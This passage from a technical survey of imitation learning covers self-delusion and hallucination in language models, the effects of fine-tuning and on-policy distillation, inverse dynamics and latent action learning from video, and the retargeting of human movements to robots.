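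Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learned to open a 15-switch padlock from recorded games played by demonstrators who knew the code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five changed at random. After pretraining, the model predicted success too confidently once it had set the last switches, because the demonstrators had always set them correctly. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, labelled with the actual outcomes. Their measure of delusion, the divergence between the predicted and true chances that the lock was open, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Accuracy at finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the extra training corrected the model's predictions about its guesses without making the guesses much better.

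This remedy needs no demonstrator, but it does need feedback on whether an answer is correct. A padlock provides that feedback by opening, whereas somebody has to check a model's claim about who wrote a paper. Douglas and colleagues left experiments with full-scale language models to future work, so self-delusion in such models is a prediction from theory with support from small systems. Chatbots' defense of wrong answers is not enough to confirm the prediction, since people defend wrong answers too and a model could have copied that from them.

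The writer's competence is also hidden, and Douglas and colleagues show that this causes a related error. In a three-round card game, a player who chooses diamonds every time always wins, a player who starts with hearts wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with diamonds win a quarter of their games. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with diamonds one time in three, even though it would then play the remaining rounds perfectly. Repeatedly retraining it on its own winning games raises that probability to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and so on toward 1.

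### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on good answers to sample questions. People write these answers from their own knowledge, and the model learns to produce them whether or not it learned the facts in pretraining. Leo Gao, John Schulman and others conjectured that this teaches a model to make claims unsupported by what it has learned.

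Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They generated 170 answers to each question, using ten sets of example questions, and classed a fact as unknown if no answer was correct. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on data sets of equal size but different composition. The test questions were about facts not in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to answer them from what it learned in pretraining. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and "reliably known" means that the model's most probable answer had been correct with all ten sets of examples.

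| Fine-tuning data | All questions, stopped early | All questions, trained to a perfect fit | Reliably known, stopped early | Reliably known, trained to a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reliably known facts | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Natural mixture, 36% unknown | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |
| Only unknown facts | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and most of the damage came late in training. When training stopped at the best point, removing the unknown facts from a mixed data set made almost no difference. Across all the runs, accuracy followed a simple line,

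$$36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the data set that consist of known and unknown facts the model has learned. The pattern also held for types of question that were absent from fine-tuning. Learning where one place is located could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

The experiment is clear evidence that learning unknown facts can damage a model's use of facts it already knew, but weaker evidence that the model learns to state things it doesn't know. No training answer in these data sets was "I don't know", so the results cannot show whether unknown facts make a model less likely to abstain.

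Gekhman and colleagues took a data set that was half unknown facts and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". With early stopping, a model trained on the original data set had answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the new data set answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Right answers therefore fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. So the training answers largely determine how a model responds to questions it can't answer. Gekhman and colleagues caution that they used one model and short factual questions.

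*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes findings by two other groups that suggest different mechanisms. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model meets an unknown question, its response imitates the responses that accompanied unknown examples in fine-tuning, which supports the original conjecture. Sun and colleagues found that learning a new fact makes its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. In that case, the model gives wrong answers because it uses new facts to answer other questions, and this need not involve a general habit of asserting.

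### Errors that arise before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining produces false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

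In one mathematical model, each person's birthday is random, and writers who are asked for it either give the right date or say that they don't know. If writers give a date 80% of the time, a language model that reproduces this rate will do the same for people whose birthdays never appeared in its training text, and those dates will be right about once in 365 attempts. The language model has copied how often the writers answer but lacks the knowledge that made their answers correct.

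The proof uses the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. This rate estimates how often the model will face a fact it has never seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. With $N$ training examples, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

$$\text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the true frequencies. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, we should expect errors on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The third term is about 0.015 when $N$ is 100 million. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could reduce its loss simply by rescaling its probabilities.

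A model could avoid all such errors by answering a fixed list of questions and otherwise saying "I don't know", but its $\delta$ would be large. Later training could therefore remove the errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always scored at least as well as abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

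The bound is a theorem about facts that follow no pattern, and the claim about benchmarks is an argument about incentives. Neither depends on the model reading its own output. Kalai and colleagues explain why a model names the wrong author, and self-delusion may explain why it then writes as if the name were correct.

### Scoring the student's own text

Developers often train a small model, called the student, to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. The simplest way is behavioural cloning on text that the teacher wrote, but the student then never sees how to continue after a mistake of its own. On-policy distillation trains it on text it wrote itself. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes the procedure:

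1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Training adjusts the student to reduce the difference between the two models' log probabilities.

The loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over text that the student writes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_S}\Big[\log \pi_S(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_T(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t})\Big],$$

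where $\pi_S$ is the student's policy and $\pi_T$ the teacher's. If the student writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives 0.01, the penalty is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. Each token is judged only by its own term, without regard to what it leads to.

On-policy distillation is close to DAgger, but the teacher supplies probabilities instead of a single correct action, and the student normally trains on fresh text instead of a growing archive. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) explicitly derived their version from DAgger in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. Like counterfactual teaching, their method does not trace the loss back through the student's choice of tokens. On the older T5 models, it improved students about twice as much as training on fixed text did.

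Thinking Machines Lab, which offers a training service that supports on-policy distillation, compared the method with further training on the teacher's text. An 8-billion-parameter student had already learned from 400,000 teacher-written responses and scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts, raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating from the student's earlier progress, the company estimated that reaching 70% with teacher-written text alone would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether one counts the computation used to produce the text.

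It also reports figures from the developers of the Qwen3 models, who started from a student that scored 55.0% after training on teacher-written text. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. Use of on-policy distillation has since spread. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA used it to train Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers.

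The teacher does not always penalise a student's mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and ignores melting. The teacher penalised the phrases that led the student astray, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it. The teacher is also a language model, and it predicts from the student's text as it would from any other text. If neither model can identify a paper's author and the student has written "Maxwell", the teacher may well give a high probability to more sentences about Maxwell. Counterfactual teaching therefore removes self-delusion only if the teacher has the hidden information.

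### What a better-informed teacher cannot pass on

Even a teacher that can produce the right fact may fail to convey it, because the reverse KL loss covers only tokens that the student writes. If the student never writes the right name, the teacher can make the wrong names less probable but gives no direct signal in favour of the right one. Thinking Machines Lab therefore used ordinary training to teach a model the contents of the lab's internal documents. The model's accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original model as teacher, then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and accuracy on the document questions to 41%. The teacher had not been trained on the documents, so the distillation presumably helped the student use facts it had already learned.

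Many researchers now give the teacher extra information on purpose. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) defines on-policy self-distillation as a method in which teacher and student are the same network, but only the teacher's input includes useful information such as a worked solution. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small teacher that was given the solution recovered from a failed attempt in 77% of cases, compared with 37% for the student. Giving the teacher an unrelated solution reduced its rate to 32%, so its advantage came from information that the student would not have when working alone.

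The same paper derives what the student can learn if training minimises the forward KL divergence, which weights each possible token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. With $z$ for what the student sees and $r$ for the teacher's extra information, the best student is the average

$$\pi_S(a \mid z) = \sum_r P(r \mid z)\,\pi_T(a \mid z, r).$$

Suppose the teacher sees each paper's title page and names the right author with probability 0.98, says "I don't know" with probability 0.01, and divides the rest among the 19 other candidates. The student can memorise the name for a paper that recurs in training. For a new paper with 20 equally likely candidates, the formula implies that the student names somebody 99% of the time, as often as the teacher does, but is right only 5% of the time. Reverse KL should do less harm here, because it favours responses that are not too improbable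 under the teacher, whoever the author is. With these numbers, the student that minimises reverse KL would say "I don't know" about 39% of the time.

*PAST* (2026) proves that a perfect teacher may teach a student nothing. The task is to write a string of all zeros or all ones. A student that picks each digit at random writes a correct ten-digit string about once in 500 attempts. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's finished string and recommends that digit at every position, so it always succeeds when it writes alone. But the student can't predict its last digit from the earlier ones. For the student, the teacher's advice is on average no different from a coin toss, so training doesn't change the student.

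These results are theoretical, but experiments with language models show related failures. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), a model solved many more competition problems when its input included a solution in any of three formats. After training on feedback from such a teacher, student models that saw only the question sometimes referred to "the given solution", as if they had information that only the teacher had received. Ortega and colleagues' account would lead us to expect this, although the students may simply have copied a phrase.

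A teacher that has the solution also doesn't need to check its work. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, reports an experiment in which models that reason at length before answering scored up to 17% lower, in relative terms, after learning from such teachers. The students had learned to skip a stage of reasoning that they needed. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that self-distillation can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty, and warns that this could lead to confident wrong answers.

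Those expressions seem to help the reasoning itself. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned four models on 800 of their own solutions, written with such expressions suppressed. All four then scored lower on AIME'24, with the strongest falling from 50% to 30%. The test has only 30 problems, and the smallest drop, from 13.3% to 6.7%, amounts to two of them, so the agreement among the models is more convincing than any single figure.

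The damage can appear late in training. *DOPD* (2026) gave extra information to the teacher only, to the student only, or to both. When only one of them had it, the student improved slightly faster at first, but its performance later declined and its output became much less varied. Someone who stopped training while the early scores looked good could therefore miss the problem.

Developers could instead choose the extra information more carefully. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of such information on three benchmarks with three student models. How much the information helped the teacher did not reliably predict how much the student would gain. A better predictor was whether the teacher's corrections were concentrated on the steps where the student had gone wrong, which developers can measure before the full training.

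## Working out actions from video

A language model can write any word in its training text, so the text contains actions the model can perform. But video of people contains no commands for a robot's motors. An imitator has grounded an observed action when it knows which of its own commands would produce that action and what effect they would have. A learner driver has seen cars slow down hundreds of times, but she grounds that observation only when she finds out how far to press the brake pedal and how quickly the car then slows.

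### Learning from state changes alone

An imitator can learn something useful from a demonstration before linking any part of it to actions. Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, consider an imitator that sees the demonstrator's successive states but not the actions. It learns by trial and error with its own reward function, which may differ from the demonstrator's. By watching, it also learns which states the demonstrator can reach from which others.

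The imitator estimates a value $V(s)$ for each state, the total future reward it can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The standard way to compute these values is the Bellman backup, which works out the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Implicit imitation adds one term to it:

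$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{\max_{a}\sum_{s'} P_I(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),\; \sum_{s'} P_D(s' \mid s)\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

Here $R(s)$ is the imitator's reward in state $s$, and $P_I(s' \mid s,a)$ is its estimate, from its own trials, of how likely command $a$ is to lead from $s$ to $s'$. $P_D(s' \mid s)$ is how often the demonstrator went from $s$ to $s'$. The last sum is the value of doing whatever the demonstrator does in $s$, and the imitator can compute it without knowing which action that is.

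Suppose a robot in a corridor could move to any of nine positions. One is a doorway worth 10 points, and the others are worth nothing. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the robot has never tried its commands here and considers all nine outcomes equally likely, its current position is worth $0.9 \times 10/9 = 1$ point. If it has seen the demonstrator go through the doorway nine times out of ten, the value rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 8.1$. Further backups pass this higher value to the positions that lead to the corridor, so the robot tends to head there. It still has to try its commands to find the one that takes it through the doorway.

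If the imitator has a command that does the same as the demonstrator's action, the extra term speeds up learning but doesn't change the true values, because the first part of the formula already includes that command. In a simulated maze with a 133-step solution, the imitator needed about 20,000 steps to learn a reliable route, while an agent without a demonstrator needed about 200,000. In another maze, the demonstrator was travelling between two other places, but the imitator still learned a risky shortcut from the demonstrator, which nearly doubled how often the imitator reached its own goal.

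The demonstrator's record is unreliable in states he rarely visits, so Price and Boutilier subtract a penalty for uncertainty before comparing his record with the imitator's own experience. A more serious problem arises when the imitator can't perform the demonstrator's action in some state. The imitator then overestimates that state's value and keeps returning to it. Watching the demonstrator more doesn't help, because the estimate of what he does is already accurate.

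Their solution is a feasibility test. For each of its commands $a$ and each possible next state $s'$, the imitator computes

$$\frac{\big|P_I(s' \mid s,a) - P_D(s' \mid s)\big|}{\sqrt{\dfrac{n_I\,\sigma_I^2 + n_D\,\sigma_D^2}{n_I + n_D}}},$$

where $n_I$ and $n_D$ count how often the imitator and the demonstrator made this transition, and $\sigma_I^2$ and $\sigma_D^2$ measure the uncertainty of the two estimates. If the ratio exceeds a critical value for any next state, command $a$ does something different from the demonstrator's action. If this is true of every command, the imitator drops the extra term in that state. Until it has enough trials to decide, it assumes that it can do what he did. The high value then brings it back to the state, where it collects the missing trials.

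Price and Boutilier assume that nothing relevant is hidden from the imitator, but their test should also detect some cases where the demonstrator knew more than it did. In the lane-changing example, the footage shows the driver changing lanes safely 60% of the time and staying in his lane otherwise. An imitator without the mirror can either change lanes, sometimes unsafely, or stay in its lane every time. Neither matches the footage, so the test would reject the transition, but only after the imitator had made several unsafe lane changes.

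A step that the imitator can't reproduce may have a substitute. In one experiment, the demonstrator could move north, south, east and west, while the imitator could move only north, south, north-east and south-west. The imitator could replace a step east with one north-east and one south. Price and Boutilier therefore let the imitator search at random for such a detour and give up after a fixed number of attempts. When the route crossed a river where the imitator lost points at every step, an imitator with this search found a way across. An imitator without the search learned to avoid the river, and an agent without a demonstrator reached the goal only once in ten runs.

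### Inferring the missing commands

In implicit imitation, the imitator does not know which actions the demonstrator took. An inverse dynamics model estimates them by giving the probability $P(a \mid s, s')$ that command $a$ caused the change from state $s$ to state $s'$. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018), the imitator learns this model before it sees a demonstration. It sends random commands, records what each one does, and trains the model on these records. The model then labels each pair of successive states in the demonstration with the most probable command, and ordinary behavioural cloning trains a policy on the labelled demonstration.

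The inverse model uses only the part of the state that describes the imitator's body, such as its joint angles, and ignores things like the position of a target. The imitator can therefore reuse the model for a new task. Learning the model took 1,000 random steps for balancing a pole, 5,000 for a two-jointed arm, and 500,000 for a simulated four-legged "ant". The resulting policy balanced the pole as well as the demonstrator, and with the ant it did almost as well as GAIL, which had the demonstrator's actions. It was worse than the other methods at driving a car up a hill. GAIL needed at least 40 times as many steps in the environment to match the policy's performance.

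In these tests the demonstrator was a program controlling the same simulated body, so there was always a command that fitted. Even then, the inverse model's answer can depend on who chose the commands in its training data. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a \mid s,s') \propto P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that generated those data. If only one command can cause the observed change, $\pi$ makes no difference. But suppose command A causes it half of the time and command B a quarter of the time. An imitator that has tried both equally often will correctly favour A, with a probability of 67%. If it then retrains the model on attempts by a poor early policy that chose B 90% of the time, the probability of A falls to 18%. The model now labels the demonstration with B, and cloning strengthens the habit. As in self-delusion, the imitator's own choices distort what it infers about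 the demonstrator.

Torabi and colleagues propose retraining the model on the imitator's later attempts when practice is possible. *Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (2020) reports that the model tends to get worse if these attempts are its only new data, especially in the early rounds, when many of them are misleading. The paper proposes controlling how much the model learns from the later attempts and how much from the original random ones.

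The best-known large application is OpenAI's work on Minecraft, described in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022). The researchers paid people to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements. An inverse dynamics model trained on 1,962 hours of this play correctly identified 90.6% of keypresses in recordings it had not seen. The researchers then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet, kept the roughly 70,000 hours that were clean enough, and used the model to label every frame with an action. They trained a policy on the labelled video by behavioural cloning.

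This division of labour works because it is easier to recognise an action than to predict one. The inverse model sees the frames after the action as well as those before it. If a menu has just opened, the player must have pressed the key that opens it. A policy has to predict that key press from the earlier frames alone. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse model needed about a hundredth as much data as behavioural cloning. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recorded play would have been enough to train it.

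The cloned policy learned to chop wood and make crafting tables, but it made only 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After it was trained further to imitate videos of the early game, and then trained with reinforcement learning, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, while people with the same goal made one in 12%. Reinforcement learning without the videos earned almost no reward. Baker and colleagues were the first to report a program that could make this tool, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes.

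Minecraft is a favourable case because the players in the videos and the policy use the same keyboard and mouse, so a recorded keypress is already a command the policy can give. A robot learning from videos of a cook shares no such commands with the cook, because their bodies differ.

### Latent actions

Latent action learning postpones the need for labels. It first invents its own codes for whatever changes between frames, and connects them to real commands at the end. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) proposed an early version, which learned a policy over such codes from video and then used a limited amount of practice to match the codes to real actions. Most current methods build on LAPO, which Schmidt and Jiang introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

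1. An inverse model receives two successive frames, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and produces a code $z_t$, the latent action.
2. A bottleneck keeps the code small, for example by allowing only a few possible values.
3. A forward model receives the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared error $\|\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1}\|^2$, where $\hat o_{t+1}$ is the prediction.
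4. The trained inverse model labels all of the video with codes, and behavioural cloning trains a latent policy to predict the code from the current frame.
5. A small network called a decoder learns to turn codes into real commands from a few recordings that include the actions.

Without the bottleneck, the code could contain the whole second frame, and the forward model would only have to copy it. A small code has to leave out everything that the forward model can work out from the first frame. In a video of a robot arm in an otherwise motionless room, the code then contains mostly the arm's action. A code such as "3" has no connection to any command until the last step.

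Now suppose there is a curtain behind the arm. In each frame, the arm and the curtain each move left or right, independently of one another. The arm's direction determines 100 pixels of the next frame and the curtain's determines 1,000, and each of these pixels ends up one unit above or below its average. A forward model that predicts the average everywhere has a squared error of 1,100. A code with two possible values can describe either the arm's direction, which reduces the error to 1,000, or the curtain's, which reduces it to 100. Training therefore favours the code for the curtain.

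The latent policy then learns to predict the curtain, and the decoder has to turn the curtain's movements into commands for the arm, which it can't do if the two are unrelated. If the wind blew in the direction the arm moved during the labelled recordings, the decoder would seem to work until the wind changed. If each object can move in two ways, a code with four values could describe both the arm and the curtain, but ten independently moving objects would require 1,024. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general analysis showing that when the models are linear, the code captures whatever varies most between frames, regardless of the cause.

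An agent that could send commands to the arm would soon learn that it controls the arm rather than the curtain, because the curtain behaves the same way whatever the command. The video contains no such interventions, so nothing in it would lead the forward model to favor the arm over the curtain.

### Experiments with moving backgrounds

In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested LAPO on four simulated bodies that run, walk or hop. They used 5,000 recordings of each and added moving background videos, a shaking camera and changes in the body's colour. With these distractors, LAPO did worse than behavioural cloning trained on only the small set of labelled recordings that LAPO also needed for its decoder.

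They then changed the method to compare frames up to ten steps apart, predict a compact summary of the next frame instead of its pixels, and train on randomly shifted and rotated images. They also removed the limit on the number of possible codes and enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. To measure the code's quality, they checked how well a linear formula could recover the true action from it, and the formula's error fell to about an eighth of its earlier value. Weakening the bottleneck helped because, as in the curtain example, a code with room for everything that moves will also include the action.

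The resulting policy scored up to twice as high as LAPO's, but only slightly higher than plain cloning on the labels. A large code still makes the policy predict the background along with the action. The most effective change was to train the codes to predict the labelled actions while the codes were still being learned. With labels for 2.5% of the recordings, this raised the score by a factor of 4.2 on average, to 0.44. Every method had the same labels, so the gain came from using them earlier.

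Nikulin and colleagues tuned the latent action methods by checking them against the true actions, which engineers usually can't do, so the scores are probably higher than they would be in practice. They also trained on three of the bodies and used labels from the fourth. Early labels helped here too, but the result was no better than cloning from those labels alone. They also cite a success, LAPA, which learned from videos of people handling objects and outperformed a robot policy trained on recordings with actions. They attribute such successes to footage in which little moves apart from what the agent controls.

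### When the codes must match the actions

The experiments don't show whether the method could fail even with perfect training and unlimited video. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) gives conditions under which it can't. Each action should have its own code, and that code should be the same in every situation. If code 1 meant "left" in the kitchen and "right" in the hall, the decoder would have to learn a separate translation for each room.

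The theorem covers a finite set of actions, and a finite set of codes at least as large. It adds a term to LAPO's loss that penalises an inverse model for being undecided between codes, and it requires both models to respond continuously to changes in the frames. Every optimal solution then has the desired properties if the following conditions hold:

- The current frame and the action completely determine the next frame, and for each action a small change in the current frame cannot make the next frame jump.
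- Different actions always have different visible effects.
- The situations in which the demonstrator takes a given action form one connected region. If he turned left only in two unconnected sets of situations, the code for "left" could differ between them.
- For any two actions, these regions overlap or at least touch. Otherwise two actions could share a code, because the situation alone would show which of them he took.

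Under these conditions, the codes match the demonstrator's actions one to one, and one labelled example of each action would be enough to translate them. Lachapelle also considers a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. Without further restrictions, the forward model could learn what he does in each situation and ignore the code, which could then be the same for every action. A demonstrator who varies his behaviour is therefore more useful for learning the codes than a perfectly consistent one.

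The curtain violates the first condition because the current frame and the arm's action don't determine how it will blow. Pushing against a wall violates the second if a light push and a hard push look the same. The theorem helps explain why a small set of codes works well in clean footage, but offers no guarantee for most internet video.

### Telling the model where to look

Fechner and colleagues proposed a remedy in February 2026 that needs no action labels while the codes are forming. A person draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and SAM 2.1, a general-purpose segmentation model, then marks the agent's pixels in every frame. The forward model's loss counts only these pixels:

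$$\frac{1}{\|M_{t+1}\|_1}\,\big\|M_{t+1} \odot (\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1})\big\|^2,$$

where the mask $M_{t+1}$ is 1 on the agent and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\|M_{t+1}\|_1$ is the number of marked pixels. In the curtain example, only the arm's 100 pixels still count, so a code with two values now describes the arm. The models still see the whole frame, including the objects that the arm handles.

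They tested this method, MaskLAM, on four simulated bodies and on ten tasks in which a robot arm manipulates objects. The table shows performance as a percentage of the demonstrator's. "Early labels" is Nikulin and colleagues' method with 128,000 labelled actions. The masks come from the simulator.

| Method | Moving bodies, plain | Moving bodies, distractors | Robot arm, plain | Robot arm, distractors |
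|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 23.6 | 7.6 | 85.1 | 63.6 |
| Early labels | 60.8 | 56.6 | 72.7 | 78.1 |
| MaskLAM | 51.3 | 37.8 | 82.8 | 84.3 |

With distractors, masking raised the moving bodies' performance about fivefold, and masks from SAM 2.1 did nearly as well as the simulator's, at 35.8%. Early labels were still clearly better than masking for these bodies, though not for the arm. Masking also more than doubled LAPO's performance on the moving bodies without distractors, so its benefit cannot come only from removing the background's influence. The tests on the moving bodies used only four background videos and the robot-arm tests used 90, whereas Nikulin and colleagues used 60. Fechner and colleagues describe both settings as easy.

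The method assumes that the agent's pixels depend mainly on the agent, which a shadow moving across the arm could violate. It may also miss actions that show only in the object. For example, a gripper's fingers may look much the same whether it squeezes a sponge lightly or firmly, so the difference shows only in the sponge, which is outside the mask. Someone still has to identify which part of the picture is the agent. The box and the early labels both supply information about what the agent controls, which the video alone doesn't contain.

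### Prediction first, commands afterwards

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that learns from internet video without extracting actions from it. In the first stage, the model learns to predict hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. This stage used more than a million hours of video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). The model predicts a compact representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact folds of a curtain.

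While the first stage learns what tends to happen next, the second uses less than 62 hours of robot recordings to learn how the representation changes when the robot carries out a particular command. (The developers call these recordings unlabelled, but they include the robot's movements.) An inverse dynamics model links actions to observations in the opposite direction, by inferring the command from an observed change.

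To perform a task, the robot receives subgoals, uses the model to predict the results of possible commands, and chooses the commands that should bring it closest to the next subgoal. *World Models* reports that this worked on real Franka robot arms without rewards or training for the particular task, and the developers report that the arms could use the model to grasp and move objects in new environments. Training used more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data.

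The recordings used in the second stage can bias the model if the person steering the robot knew something they don't show. Suppose he lifted harder when he knew a box was heavy. If the boxes all look alike, hard lifts in the data will tend to be of heavy boxes, and the model may underestimate how fast a light box would rise if the robot lifted it hard. Choosing commands at random, as Torabi and colleagues do, would avoid this, but a robot that moves at random may seldom pick anything up.

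Planning also depends on what information the first stage kept. If the representation omits how firmly the gripper holds a cup, the robot can't plan its grip, however many commands it considers. Like Price and Boutilier's imitator, the robot learns what is possible from observation and doesn't have to copy anyone's choices. However, someone else has to supply V-JEPA 2's subgoals.

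## Transferring movements from a human body to a robot

Latent action methods have to infer which changes in a video are actions. If the video shows a person's hands clearly, engineers can skip this step by tracking the hands and converting their movements into commands for a robot. They still have to decide which robot movement counts as equivalent to a given human movement. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, call this the correspondence problem.

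### What counts as the same movement

A person can copy another's movement in more than one way, even when their bodies are similar. If a demonstrator raises his left arm, someone facing him could raise her own left arm or, as in a mirror, her right. Dolphins that imitate human trainers use their tails to copy the trainers' leg movements. When two bodies have different numbers of joints, there is no simple one-to-one match between their actions.

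In the formal version, the imitator divides the demonstrator's behaviour into $k$ segments. Segment $i$ consists of an action $a_i^D$, possibly made up of several smaller movements, and the state $s_i^D$ that it leads to. Starting from a corresponding state, the imitator looks for actions $a_i^I$, leading to states $s_i^I$, that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big((s_i^D, a_i^D),\,(s_i^I, a_i^I)\big),$$

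where $d$ measures how different two segments are. The imitator also needs a correspondence, which is a set of paired states and a set of paired actions. The two sets have to be consistent, so that corresponding actions begun in corresponding states lead to corresponding states. A correspondence can be partial. For example, it may match the demonstrator's arms to a robot's and leave out his legs, since the robot may have none.

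The choice of $d$ and $k$ determines what the imitator copies. If $d$ ignores the states, only the movements count. If $d$ ignores the actions, only the sequence of states counts, or only the final result if $k$ is also 1.

Suppose a person unscrews a jar in four quarter-turns. Each time, she closes her fingers on the lid, twists her wrist by 90 degrees, opens her fingers and turns her wrist back. The imitator is a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper that opens to 12 centimetres, and the lid is 5 centimetres wide. There are at least three ways to imitate her correctly:

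- **Matching joint positions.** Her fingers are half bent around the lid, so the gripper closes halfway, which leaves 6 centimetres between its fingers. The robot makes every twist in the right order and never touches the lid.
- **Matching the path of the hand.** The gripper goes where her palm went and turns as it turned. The lid comes off in four quarter-turns if the gripper closes at the right moments, but the path of a palm doesn't show when those are.
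- **Matching the outcome.** The gripper closes on the lid once and, if the robot's wrist can rotate that far, turns it through 360 degrees without letting go. If the outcome is only that the jar is open, smashing it would count as well.

Each of these has zero error by its own measure and a large error by at least one of the others. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn accept that whether two behaviours match depends on who is judging and what they care about.

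In *Do as I Do*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn show how much the choice of measure matters. A simulated three-jointed arm folded up anticlockwise, and arms of the same total length with two to six joints tried to imitate it. Each imitator tried small random rotations and kept a library of the ones that brought the end of its arm closest to the end of the demonstrator's. The three- and four-jointed arms did about equally well, and the two-jointed arm did somewhat worse. When only the final position counted, one imitator unexpectedly folded up clockwise.

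*Abstraction Levels for Robotic Imitation* (Lopes, Melo and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes between copying a movement, copying its effect on objects and pursuing the goal behind it. Copying effects avoids most of the difficulty caused by differences between human and robot bodies, because the robot only has to move the object as the demonstrator did. But the robot must already be able to predict how its own actions affect objects. Most engineers who train robots on human video today copy movements, and reduce the difficulty by describing human and robot movements with the same variables.

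### Retargeting and shared action spaces

The video usually comes from a camera on the person's head. The viewpoint matters because, as Lopes and colleagues explain, someone who waves goodbye sees the back of her own hand, while the person she is waving to sees the palm. A camera on the head records roughly what a robot with a camera on its own head would see.

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn such video into robot actions. Software first estimates how the camera moved and where 21 points on each hand were in every frame. It combines the two to find the wrist's position in the room, so that a turn of the head isn't mistaken for a movement of the hand. The action for the arm is the change in the wrist's position and orientation since the start of a short sequence. If the person's hand moves 20 centimetres to the right, the robot's hand should do the same,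 and the robot's controller calculates which joints to turn.

The fingers need more work because a robot's fingers differ from a person's in length and in how they bend. Retargeting is the conversion of a recorded human pose into a pose that the robot's body can adopt. A simple version chooses the robot's joint angles $q$ to minimise

$$\sum_{j} \big\| f_j(q) - \lambda\, p_j \big\|^2 ,$$

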